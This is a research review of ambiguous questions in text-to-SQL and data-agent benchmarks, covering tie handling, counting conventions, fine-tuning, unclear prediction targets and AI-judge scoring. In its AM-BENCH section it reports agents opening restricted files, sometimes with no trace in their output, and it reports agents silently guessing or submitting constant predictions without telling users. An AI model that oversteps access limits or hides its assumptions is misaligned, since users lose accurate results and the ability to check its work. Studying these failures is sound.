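Asking a model the same question several times doesn't reliably bring out the other interpretation. For 55 random sets, each model answered five times with a prompt that asked only for SQL. The five answers contained both interpretations in at most 14 sets for any model, while a single response from Sonnet with the usual prompt contained both in 34. A model's repeated answers usually agreed on one of two valid interpretations, so their agreement didn't show that the other was wrong. Some systems treat such agreement as a sign that an answer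 is right.

Access to the data made little difference to accuracy. Models could run up to six rounds of five queries before answering, and saw twenty rows of each result. Sol answered 61 of 100 BIRD questions correctly this way, compared with 59 without exploring first. But the test doesn't measure whether a model that sees a tie will mention it, because BIRD doesn't score explanations.

### Convention, simplicity or wording

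A model that gives only one answer has to pick one interpretation of the question. It may have learned to choose as benchmark authors do, since BIRD and Spider are public and their reference queries mostly keep only one of the tied rows and count joined rows.

The generated sets seem to support this. In 61 of the tie and counting sets, one interpretation matches the benchmarks' convention. Of the models' main answers in these sets that matched either interpretation, 76–91% followed the convention, depending on the model. But the conventional query is also shorter, so a preference for simple SQL would produce the same result.

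The result is the opposite on BIRD's own questions. On the tie and counting questions where two of the researchers accepted both interpretations, 90 of the models' answers matched the alternative and 37 matched BIRD's reference.

| | Generated sets | BIRD questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tie question | "top 10" | A single highest or lowest item |
| Typical counting question | Attendees, trade records or qualifying entries | Accounts, patients or cards |
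| Answers that follow the convention | 76–91% for each model | 37 of 127 (29%) |

The models' answers tend to go against BIRD's references only on questions about ties and counts. The 79 questions also include some about joins, and the published totals imply that answers to those favoured the reference by 43 to 9.

This is strong evidence that these four models were not mainly imitating BIRD. If they were, they should follow its convention most closely on BIRD's own questions. A general preference for short queries doesn't explain their choices either, because the models often wrote the longer query on those questions.

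Differences in wording explain more of the pattern. BIRD's counting questions tend to name the thing to count, as in "How many accounts", so a model that adds `DISTINCT` is counting what the question names. The generated requests were meant to leave the choice open, and several use words such as "entries" or "records" that fit a count of rows. Simplicity can't explain much of the difference for counts, because `DISTINCT` is only one extra word.

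The simplicity of the query may still affect how models handle ties. Returning everyone with the greatest height takes one short nested query, but keeping all the rows tied for tenth place takes a longer query in SQLite, which all 12 databases use. The preference for exactly ten rows might therefore be weaker on a system that accepts `WITH TIES`, but Xu's team did not test such a system.

The hints that BIRD calls evidence may also lead models to keep ties. For the question about the hero with the lowest attribute value, the hint defines this as `MIN(attribute_value)`. A model that follows the hint closely will find the minimum and compare each row with it, which returns every tied hero. Pei and colleagues tell their AI judge to reject `ORDER BY` with `LIMIT 1` when the evidence specifies `MAX` or `MIN`, and to accept either form otherwise. That rule is too strict, because such a hint defines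 the value to look for but not how many rows to return, but it shows that people readily connect the hint with one form of query.

A direct test would be to ask the same tie questions with and without the hint, and with "the highest" in place of "top 10". Until someone does this, wording is the explanation that best fits both sets of results, but we are inferring it from two groups of questions that differ in several ways.

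### What fine-tuning adds

General-purpose models may not follow BIRD's convention by default, but developers can train it into them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, and many text-to-SQL systems use BIRD's training questions for this. Pei and colleagues compared 19 systems on the 500 questions of BIRD Mini-Dev, using execution accuracy and ROSE, their AI-based measure of whether a query answers the question. Five of the systems show the range:

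| System | Fine-tuned for text-to-SQL | Execution accuracy | ROSE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 55.7% | 88.9% | 33.2 |
| OmniSQL-32B | Yes, mainly on a large synthetic dataset | 68.9% | 79.5% | 10.6 |
| CSC-SQL-32B | Yes | 71.5% | 78.3% | 6.8 |
| RESDSQL-3B | Yes | 35.9% | 34.6% | −1.3 |
| CodeS-15B | Yes | 50.8% | 49.0% | −1.8 |

GPT-5 scored almost 16 points below CSC-SQL on execution accuracy but more than 10 points above it on ROSE. Pei and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches models to imitate a benchmark's style, which raises agreement with the reference more than it raises correctness. They point to OmniSQL, which learned mostly from other data and has a larger gap between the two scores than the other fine-tuned systems. CodeS and RESDSQL score higher on execution accuracy than on ROSE, so some of their queries must match the reference even though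 the judge rejects them. For example, Jin's audit found that a version of CodeS had left out the same `DISTINCT` as the annotator.

The comparison with GPT-5 exaggerates the effect, because the gap also grows with a model's general ability. The gap was 9.4 points for GPT-3.5, which also lacked this fine-tuning. Alpha-SQL-32B is a fairer comparison because it uses a model of the same size and family as CSC-SQL but relies on prompting. Its gap is 11.7 points, about five more than CSC-SQL's and only one more than OmniSQL's.

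It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from open choices. For four systems that Pei's team examined more closely, faulty references accounted for about 45% of the disagreements between the two measures and ambiguous questions for about 10%. The judge's instructions exclude differences in tie handling from the ambiguous group, so the study gives no separate figure for ties. The study supports the general claim that models learn a benchmark's conventions through fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model is more likely to write `LIMIT 1`.

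### What retrieved examples and written rules add

A system can also pass on a convention without training, by putting earlier queries into the prompt. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with 1,393 new tasks built on BIRD's development databases. For each task, a search program finds earlier BIRD queries that may help, and a model uses them to write a new query.

One task asks for the male Marvel superheroes "who have the maximum strength attribute value", ranked by height. The search returned 14 earlier queries, only about four of them relevant. One relevant query counted the heroes with the highest strength by comparing each value with the maximum. Another result, for a question about "the superhero with the highest strength", sorted the heroes and kept one row. The model followed the second pattern and returned a single hero, omitting the others who shared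 the maximum.

This was a mistake and not a silent choice, because "superheroes" is plural and there would be no reason to rank a single hero by height. The example still shows how a retrieved query can bring in a convention that the new question rules out. The one-row pattern is also very common in the search results. Zhou, Shi and colleagues counted 10,619 occurrences of `LIMIT 1` among the matched query fragments.

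A single case can't show how often this happens, and the published account doesn't include the model's answer to the same task without examples. Retrieval helped overall, raising accuracy from 54.3% to 61.0% with OpenSearch-SQL, the best system tested. It often did so by supplying facts that a model could hardly guess, such as which columns join two tables. But the same examples can also lead a model to copy the way they handle ties.

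Written rules make the convention explicit. *APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a database using 49 written tips, which another model drew up from a random tenth of BIRD's training cases. One tip is to use `LIMIT` with `ORDER BY` when a question asks for a "top N" or a "single extreme value". Words such as "highest", "lowest", "most" and "best" trigger this tip automatically. Another is to count all occurrences in ratios and percentages, including duplicates, unless the question asks for distinct counts.

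None of the 49 tips mentions ties. The trigger also matches only certain words, so it can't distinguish "the superhero with the highest strength" from "all superheroes with the highest strength". The model may still ignore the tip when the question plainly asks for everyone. Cao and colleagues report that their tips improve accuracy, but they tested them all together, so the effect of the `LIMIT` rule alone is unknown. The rule should often help on BIRD, since most of the references follow it. On a company's own data, it would apply the same convention for users who never chose it.

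## How agents proceed when longer tasks are underspecified

The models in Xu's tests made each open choice in a single query, so a reader could find it in a few lines of SQL. A data agent may make such a choice early in a long series of steps. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* that, for each question, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the model about 30 times, queried the database about ten times and ran Python code about eleven times.

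Each step builds on earlier ones. If an agent decides at the start to count lab records instead of patients, it will then join, group and compare those counts, and it may report a trend without mentioning what it counted. It has little reason to revisit the choice in later steps, because their inputs look the way its plan led it to expect.

### A bike-rental forecast from start to finish

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a forecasting competition, where the original task is to predict how many bikes people rent each hour. The training table gives the time, the weather and three counts: casual riders, registered riders and the total. The agent uses it to build a model that predicts the total for a second table, which lacks all three counts.

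To make the task underspecified, the researchers renamed the total `val_1` and removed the other two counts. They added an invented column, `val_2`, gave the weather columns code names and asked only for a prediction of the "value". An agent using Google's Gemini 3 Flash then proceeded as follows:

1. It took `val_1` and `val_2` to be the casual and registered riders.
2. It added them to make a new column, which it called `count`.
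3. It trained a prediction model on that column.
4. It predicted `count` for the second table and submitted a valid file.

Steps 2 to 4 were reasonable if step 1 was right. The file scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 on the original task. When the agent could ask a question first, it learned which column to predict and scored 0.937 again.

### Checks that inherit the interpretation

Before submitting, an agent would normally test its model on some training rows that it had set aside. Stoisser and colleagues don't describe Gemini's checks, but simple arithmetic shows what this one could miss. Suppose the model predicts the agent's `count` column perfectly. On each row that the agent set aside:

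error in the agent's check = prediction − (`val_1` + `val_2`) = 0

error against the intended target = prediction − `val_1` = `val_2`

The invented column holds the same values as the real one in a different order, so the predictions would average about twice the right number. The agent's check would still show no error. A better model would only predict the wrong column more closely.

Rerunning the code or counting the output rows would miss the problem too, because these checks only test whether the work follows the plan the agent has already adopted. A useful check would have to test the interpretation. Casual and registered riders would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same set of hourly counts, so comparing the two columns could have cast doubt on step 1, although it would not have shown which column to predict. The researchers tried six ways of guessing the intended column across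 their tasks, some of which used other AI models. These were right 49–63% of the time, and none was reliably better than chance.

### Unclear targets and unclear objectives

Ambig-DS contains 51 tasks with an unclear prediction target, all altered in the same way as the bike task. In another 61, the target is clear but the prompt no longer explains how the submission will be scored. One of these is to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. The original scoring measures how well a submission ranks the requests by probability of success. Without that information, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted only zeros and ones, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340.

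Each altered task is paired with its fully specified original, and the original evaluator scores both. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "With a question" means the agent could ask one question about the altered task before starting.

| Model | Target: original | Target: unclear | Target: with a question | Objective: original | Objective: unclear | Objective: with a question |
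|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

When the target column was unclear, the agents submitted predictions for the wrong one in 39–63% of runs, about what choosing between the two columns at random would give. The intended column is the one that the source task used, so an agent that chose the other wasn't necessarily being unreasonable, but it did fail by not telling the user that it had guessed. The loss in score shows how much a wrong guess can hurt the user's results.

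On the target tasks, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly named the gap in the task in its reasoning or code in 64% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%, while the other two models almost never did. No model's final answer invited the user to change the choice the agent had made in more than 4% of runs.

Stoisser and colleagues count all the other runs as silent. This is a strict standard, because in 12–75% of runs, depending on the model, the final answer named the choice, and an attentive user could have objected even though the answer didn't invite a correction. In the remaining 25–88%, the answer mentioned no assumption.

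When the objective was unclear, the agents pursued a different one in 5–18% of runs. In another 8–49%, they submitted a copied baseline or a constant prediction. The researchers count both as silent failures, for a total of 16–62%. The upper figure probably overstates the effect of the unclear objective, because for four of the five models, the rate of copied or constant submissions barely changed when the agent could ask about the scoring.

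No agent explicitly said in its working that the objective was missing. One likely reason is that nothing in the data shows that a scoring rule is missing, whereas two unexplained columns are visible there. For a similar reason, agents in Xu's tests did not mention ties.

### What one question recovered

An agent allowed to ask could look through the data and then write one question of up to 50 words. Another AI model answered it truthfully but gave no information beyond what was asked. Allowing a question recovered 60–89% of the lost score on the target tasks and most or all of it on the objective tasks. Wrong-target submissions fell to 2–4% for three models, but GPT-5.4 still made them in 24% of runs and GPT-5.4 Nano in 18%.

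The agents were much worse at judging when a question was necessary. When simply allowed to ask, they asked on 79–100% of the altered tasks but also on 33–100% of the originals, where nothing was missing. Most of the unnecessary questions asked about style or details already in the prompt, or asked for help with the modelling.

A stricter instruction told agents to ask only if the prompt and data couldn't settle the matter, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The share of original tasks on which agents asked questions fell to 8% or less, but four of the five models now asked on at most 16% of the tasks with an unclear objective. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, asking on 94% of the tasks with an unclear target, 70% of those with an unclear objective and none of the originals. This suggests that agents can judge well when to ask, although the test is easier than real work because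 each task has only one deliberate gap and someone always knows the answer.

### Missing goals, sources and rules

Longer tasks can also leave open which sources an agent should use or what it may do. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks, including sales reports, log summaries and server repairs. Each task has one fully specified version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

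| Gap | Example of the ambiguous version | Example of the missing version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Asks for "a suitable summary" of a file when the intended task is to count its lines | Names the file but gives no task |
| Context | Mentions available sources for a sales report without identifying the authoritative one | Also omits the tool for submitting the report |
| Constraint | Bans clearly secret material but describes private files as useful for the submission | Drops the ban and suggests using any material that seems useful |

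Huang's team ran five models with four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in all. A harness is the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. To succeed, a run had to complete the original task and obey the original restrictions, even if the altered version no longer included them.

| Version | Completed | Obeyed restrictions | Succeeded | Asked for information |
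|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

These success rates measure how often agents met requirements they couldn't fully see. An agent that wrote a sensible summary of the file would fail because the evaluator wanted the number of lines. The scoring in the last row is especially harsh because the scheduling request in that group encouraged agents to open material that the evaluator treated as forbidden. The low scores show how far a completed task can depart from what the user intended, but they aren't evidence that agents acted unreasonably.

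An agent can also act differently across runs and still produce the same output. In one log-analysis task, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro produced identical reports in all twelve runs that Huang's team compared, although it had opened restricted files in some of them.

When tasks lacked context, agents used 55–69% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than they did on the fully specified versions, but still succeeded far less often.

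Agents that did well on complete instructions did not reliably do well on incomplete ones. The table's first column averages the success rates that Huang and colleagues report for each pairing of model and harness. The last column shows the share of incomplete tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Model or harness | Success, fully specified | Success, six incomplete versions | All three runs succeeded |
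|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 24.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| Codex harness | 81% | 22.2% | 9.7% |
| NanoBot harness | 80% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| NullClaw harness | 76% | 19.9% | 12.1% |
| OpenClaw harness | 69% | 20.7% | 10.0% |

The two GPT models led on complete instructions but came fourth and last on incomplete ones. The best harness depended on the model. Replacing OpenClaw with NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on the incomplete versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 with NanoBot was the best of the 20 pairings, at 30.6%.

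Agents that asked for information received no reply, so Huang's team estimated what an answer might have been worth. For each run:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified version. The estimate for missing goals rises from 12.5% to 36.6%, but the other five estimates rise by only 3–10 points, mainly because agents seldom asked. The method assumes that an answer restores everything missing, so the real gain could be smaller.

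The harness also affected how often agents asked for clarification. In NullClaw, the models asked in 26.6% of runs on the incomplete versions, compared with 8.5–10.7% for the same models in the other three harnesses. Testing a model in only one harness therefore can't show how readily it asks in general. If the agents' questions were answered, NullClaw would move from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead.

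### Well-cited reports on a different question

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three of these agents vaguer versions of questions from existing benchmarks. To decide what to remove, the team studied how three junior researchers had reworded their own questions after an unsatisfactory report. Their original questions had most often left out the scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer.

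An AI model sorted the responses into three groups: Ask (the agent requested clarification), Assume (it stated an assumption and continued) and Unaware (it showed no sign of noticing a gap). The model's labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses (κ = 0.92). The paper gives the total number of responses as 1,922, but that is also the number of vaguer questions, and three agents answered them, so the true total may be higher. The table shows the range across three benchmarks for the vaguest questions.

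| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

On the vaguest questions, the reports' scores for covering what the original question asked fell by 26–65%. But the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for went from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant.

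One original question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report focused mainly on patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because that tests whether each source supports its claim, not whether the report meets the user's need. The limitation is the same as in the bike forecast.

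But Unaware isn't always a failure, because an agent can reasonably answer some edited questions as they stand. One asks about the drug's use for bleeding in general, which is broader than the original question. Other edits remove information the agent needs, such as one that replaced the name of a fungus with "a fungus" in a question about its response to temperature.

In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more of their score than reports in the Unaware group. This doesn't show that stating an assumption caused the larger loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap makes any guess less likely to match the original question.

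The agents also took fewer search terms from the user's question and used more that came not from the question, their earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen's team takes this as a sign that the agents relied more on what they had learned in training. On the vaguest questions, the agents found more new documents but made no more use of them in later searches. More searching can't recover a detail that only the user knows.

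### Whether a failure analysis can recognise a defensible plan

Ma and colleagues' Data Agent Benchmark seems to reveal a different weakness. Its 104 questions require agents to combine data from several databases, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly on a single attempt. The team attributes 90% of wrong answers to faulty planning or implementation and only 11% to choosing the wrong data, although its separate figures for planning (31%) and implementation (57%) add up to 88%.

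These figures come from an AI judge that examined 196 failed attempts. The judge saw the reference answer and had to mark at least one fault in each. Its instructions define an incorrect plan as one that can't produce the reference answer even if executed perfectly. A plan that follows a different valid interpretation meets this definition, so the category doesn't distinguish defensible plans from wrong ones.

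The problem appears in an example from Ma's team, where the agent must find which decade of publication has the highest average rating, among decades with at least ten rated books. The agent averaged the ratings of each book and then averaged those results within each decade. Ma's team calls this plan incorrect because the reference averages all the individual ratings in a decade together.

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one book has 100 ratings that average 4 and another has a single rating of 5. The mean of the two books' averages is 4.5, but the mean of all 101 ratings is about 4.01. The agent's plan looks defensible because the question doesn't specify whether books or ratings should count equally, just as the film question in Xu's work doesn't specify how to average daily prices.

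The implementation category has the same weakness. The judge's prompt lists, as an example of an arithmetic error, computing an overall average by dividing by the number of distinct entities instead of the number of records. This is sometimes a mistake, but sometimes the question leaves the counting unit open. Either of the two largest categories could therefore contain defensible answers.

Many of the failures are real. One agent ignored the condition that books have a perfect average rating, another looked at only 200 reviews, and a third searched for "MALE" in a way that also matched "FEMALE". To remove ambiguity, two authors on Ma's team solved every question independently. When they disagreed over the wording, they revised it and had another author try the question. This should have removed most of the open choices, though the decade question evidently remained ambiguous.

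Further checks on the judge don't show how many defensible plans remain. One author reviewed 30 attempts and fully agreed with the judge on 20. A second AI judge put planning at 42% and implementation at 44%, so even the division between these two is uncertain. Agreement on the categories still wouldn't show how many plans were defensible, because every judge applied the same definitions.

The results don't contradict those from Ambig-DS. Ma's team tried to remove open choices from its questions, while Stoisser's team put one into every task, so neither benchmark measures how often such choices cause problems in ordinary work. A judge looking for defensible plans among the 196 failures would first have to decide, without seeing the reference answer, whether the question allows the agent's calculation.

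## How to score a question that has more than one right answer

A benchmark with a single reference answer gives an agent no credit for a defensible answer that follows another interpretation. The argument for giving full credit has three premises:

1. The question's wording allows the interpretation that the agent used.
2. Nothing the agent could consult rules that interpretation out.
3. A score should measure whether the agent answered the question.

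If all three premises are true, the scorer should mark the answer right. There is a serious objection to each premise, and some of these objections are correct for particular questions.

### Whether convention or the singular settles the wording

An agent can use shared habits to interpret a question's wording, but habits for handling ties vary with the group that wrote the question. All but one of 255 benchmark references take "between" to include both endpoints, so an agent can reasonably do the same. If nearly every analyst also returned one row for "the tallest superhero", an agent should perhaps follow them. But Xu and colleagues point out that a model that follows BIRD's convention would be right on BIRD and wrong, for the same wording, on questions that Spider imported from older datasets. The agent would have to know who wrote the question to choose the right convention.

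A scorer still has to decide how many exceptions a convention can have before it no longer settles how to interpret a question. Xu's team set a low threshold, testing only the types of choice where at least 1% of references take the less common interpretation. Missing values and cutoffs are just above it, at 1.6% each, and a scorer could reasonably treat those choices as settled. Ties (12.3%) and counting units (8.6%) are well above it.

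When three superheroes tie for tallest, one name answers "the tallest superhero" no better than all three do, even though the singular noun seems to favour one row. The singular does rule out some answers, such as a list of the ten tallest heroes. A small change in wording can settle whether to return one name or all three. If the question asks for "any one of the tallest heroes", an agent that returns all three is wrong.

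### What the agent could have looked up

If a company's documentation has a rule for tied rows and the agent could have read it but didn't, the agent should lose the mark. The evaluator therefore has to check premise 2 for each question, and the verdict can depend on what the agent had access to. An answer that is defensible from a model that sees only a description of the tables may be wrong from an agent that could search the documentation. Access to the data isn't enough, because the rows can show that there is a tie but not how the asker wants it handled.

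Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, apply a similar test to benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. They hold that a single reference decision is justified only when the policy and the case determine it, given everything the model can see and any outside knowledge it may use. One of the benchmarks they audited, PolicyGuardBench, fails this test in a way that a program can detect, because its strict test set has 60 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels.

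BIRD's training questions are public, so a developer could learn from them that BIRD's annotators usually kept one row. Whether an agent should get credit for copying that habit depends on what the score is for.

### What a score should measure

Following an organization's conventions can be a valuable skill. A finance department may always count customers the same way, and an agent that learns this from earlier queries will need far fewer corrections. A benchmark can test this skill directly by giving the agent some of the department's queries and scoring whether it follows the conventions in them. BIRD's score combines this skill with the ability to answer the question, and the conventions are those of BIRD's annotators, which a company may not share.

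A more practical objection is that one fixed reference treats every system alike, so it can still rank them even if all the scores are too low. That would be true if all systems chose the reference's interpretation equally often. Suppose that an open choice changes the answer to a share q of the questions, and that systems A and B are equally accurate apart from which interpretation they choose. If A takes the reference's interpretation on a share r<sub>A</sub> of those questions and B on a share r<sub>B</sub>, then:

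A's score − B's score = q × (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)

The safer estimate for BIRD's development set is that 5% of questions have more than one right answer (q = 5%). At that rate, a system that picks the reference answer on 90% of those questions scores three percentage points higher than an otherwise equal system that picks it on 30%. That difference is enough to rank the worse of two systems first if their real abilities differ by two points.

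In practice, benchmark errors don't affect all systems equally. After Jin and colleagues corrected their sample of BIRD questions, the 16 agents' scores changed by between −7% and +31% relative to their original values. The corrections fixed faulty references as well as unclear wording, so ambiguity accounts for only part of the change.

The argument therefore holds for a question like "Who is the tallest superhero?" when no documentation covers ties. However, each extra accepted answer gives a wrong query another chance to match by luck. The size of this risk depends on the scoring rule.

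### Four rules for one three-way tie

Suppose Cedar in the invented superhero table is also 410 centimetres tall. Alder, Birch and Cedar now tie for tallest, and Dune is far shorter. The reference query sorts the heroes and keeps one row, which happens to be Alder's.

Under the strictest rule, only Alder is right. A scorer can instead treat tied rows as interchangeable, as Xu's team does in its own tests, and accept any one of the three names. It can also store several results and accept a match with any of them. Here it would need four, one for each hero and one for the full list. An AI judge can also read the query and decide whether it answers the question. The last column below is based on the instructions for ROSE, the AI-based measure by Pei and colleagues.

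| Agent's result | Single reference | Tied rows interchangeable | Four stored results | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Birch | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| All three, from a comparison with the maximum | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| All three, from `LIMIT 3` | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Alder and Birch | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
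| Dune | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The `LIMIT 3` query always returns three heroes, so it gets the full list here only because exactly three tie for tallest. Comparing results on this one database can't detect the error, but a judge that reads the query can. Running both queries on a second database with a different number of tied heroes would also reveal it, without a judge.

Storing every acceptable result quickly becomes impractical. If ten rows tie for the last three places, there are 120 lists of the right length, plus the full list. It is easier to combine two of the rules by storing one query for each interpretation and treating tied rows as interchangeable within the shorter list. To check such a list, a program needs to:

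1. find the value in the last row of the reference's list
2. make sure that every row with a better value is in the agent's list
3. make sure that different rows with exactly that value fill the remaining places

The agent may return only names, in which case the program has to look up their values in the database.

### The odds that an arbitrary pick matches

When a scorer accepts only one of m tied rows, an agent that also keeps one row is partly gambling. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the reference query picked tied row i, and q<sub>i</sub> the chance that the agent's query picks it. If the picks are independent, then:

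chance of a match = p<sub>1</sub>q<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>q<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>m</sub>q<sub>m</sub>

If each of the rows is equally likely to be the reference answer, every p<sub>i</sub> is 1/m. The q values add up to 1, so the chance of a match is 1/m whatever the agent does. For the three heroes, the chance is one in three. If ten rows tie for three places, it falls to one in 120.

Agents may do better than this because the picks are often not independent. If the agent's query and the reference query run on the same database engine and the same file, they may read the table in the same order, sort it the same way and keep the same row every time. This is more likely when the two queries are very similar. A query that joins the tables in a different order, or uses a window function, may keep a different row that is just as good an answer.

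The advantage can disappear if the stored result came from a different engine. *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, Emergence AI's account of its work with Spider 2.0-Snow, explains that the benchmark runs on Snowflake but inherits queries written for BigQuery. The company investigated 32 results that didn't match the reference and traced one to a missing sort column that would have broken a tie. It counts this as its own system's error. But if the question didn't specify that column, the system made an arbitrary pick that differed from the stored one.

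### What Spider 2.0 and sql-eval accept

The evaluation settings in *Spider 2.0* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name, allow more than one reference table per question. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which copied the official comparison line by line, confirms that a prediction passes if it matches at least one of them. The comparison also allows extra columns and a small numerical difference, and counts missing values as zero.

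Authors can also limit the comparison to certain columns. One question asks for a report on the performance of seven large technology stocks this year without saying which columns to include. The scorer checks only the stock symbols and the change since January.

Emergence AI counted 1,544 stored result files for the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, or nearly three per question. These files may cover different interpretations or just different layouts, so the count doesn't establish that the benchmark accepts both ways of handling a tie. Allowing extra columns doesn't help with ties either, because a full list of tied heroes has extra rows and passes only if someone stored that list.

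Even three files per question may be far too few. Emergence AI found an average of 10 to 12 open points per question. With only two options for each, ten open points would give 1,024 combinations. Many of these would return the same result and others would be far-fetched, but an author can't be expected to work through them all.

Defog, a company that builds text-to-SQL models, has an open-source scoring program called sql-eval. Defog's *SQL Generation Evaluation* says that the program runs the reference query and the model's query and compares the results. One reference query can represent several right answers (Wong, 2023, *Open-sourcing SQLEval*). If the query lists alternative columns in curly brackets, as in `{id,name}`, the program accepts the ID, the name or both. With n alternative columns, it accepts 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 combinations.

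These alternatives vary the columns returned, not the rows. One of Wong's examples asks for the top three restaurants in New York and lists four acceptable queries, which differ in whether they return IDs, names or ratings. All four end in `LIMIT 3`, so none would return a fourth restaurant that tied with the third. The version of sql-eval that Wong describes therefore accepts several results for a question but has no way to mark alternative treatments of a tie.

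### Rescoring BIRD with two accepted interpretations

To measure how much using a single reference answer lowers the models' scores, Xu's team rescored its four models' answers to the 79 BIRD questions on which two of the researchers had accepted both interpretations.

The models averaged 25% accuracy when scored against BIRD's references and 57% when either interpretation was accepted. The test still wasn't trivial, since 43% of answers were wrong.

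On 17 questions, all four models returned the alternative, which accounts for 68 of the 99 extra correct answers. The superhero question is one of these. Three others are:

| BIRD question, shortened | BIRD's reference | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses of the budget with the lowest amount remaining | 1 expense | 2 tied expenses |
| Banned cards with a white border | 258 rows | 89 cards |
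| Patients with a certain diagnosis and a normal protein level | 780 lab records | 37 patients |

The last two questions ask how many cards or people there are, so a stricter reviewer would call their reference answers wrong and accept only the models' answers. If that reviewer is right, the 57% includes some credit for wrong answers that matched BIRD's.

The effect on BIRD's overall score is much smaller. The 99 answers average about 25 per model on a development set of about 1,530 questions, so accepting both interpretations would raise the average score by about 1.6 points. The true effect could be larger, because Xu's program misses some open choices and the rescoring allows only two interpretations per question. Xu and colleagues note that stronger prompting could change the figures.

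### ROSE, an AI judge with two stages

In ROSE, which Pei's team released in April 2026, a reasoning model plays two roles.

The Prover receives the question, any evidence, a description of the database, and the agent's query with its result, but not the reference. It first sets out what the answer should contain, then describes what the query does, and then accepts or rejects the query.

The Refuter also receives the reference and tries to overturn an acceptance. It can reject the agent's query, label the reference as faulty, or accept both queries as valid interpretations of the question. If the results of the two queries match, ROSE skips the Prover, and the Refuter only checks whether the agent's query reached the right result by luck. The agent's query scores 1 if it runs and passes these checks, and 0 otherwise.

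Both roles have instructions to accept a query that returns either one of the tied rows or all of them, unless the question or evidence specifies how to handle ties. The Prover may also accept a second sort column not mentioned in the question, such as last name, but it should reject a list of ten products when the question is about the top-selling one. All the examples concern a single highest item, so it is less clear how the judge would treat a request for the top ten films when 72 qualify with ties.

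Pei's team compared ROSE with the verdicts of experts on 585 queries. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa.

| Measure | All 585 queries | BIRD (322) | Spider (263) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Prover alone, using OpenAI's o3 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| ROSE, using o3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ROSE, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| ROSE, using DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

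The best previous measure, also an AI judge, reached 0.57. Adding the Refuter raised o3's agreement from 0.61 to 0.80, so the reference query is still useful evidence even when it isn't the standard for a correct answer.

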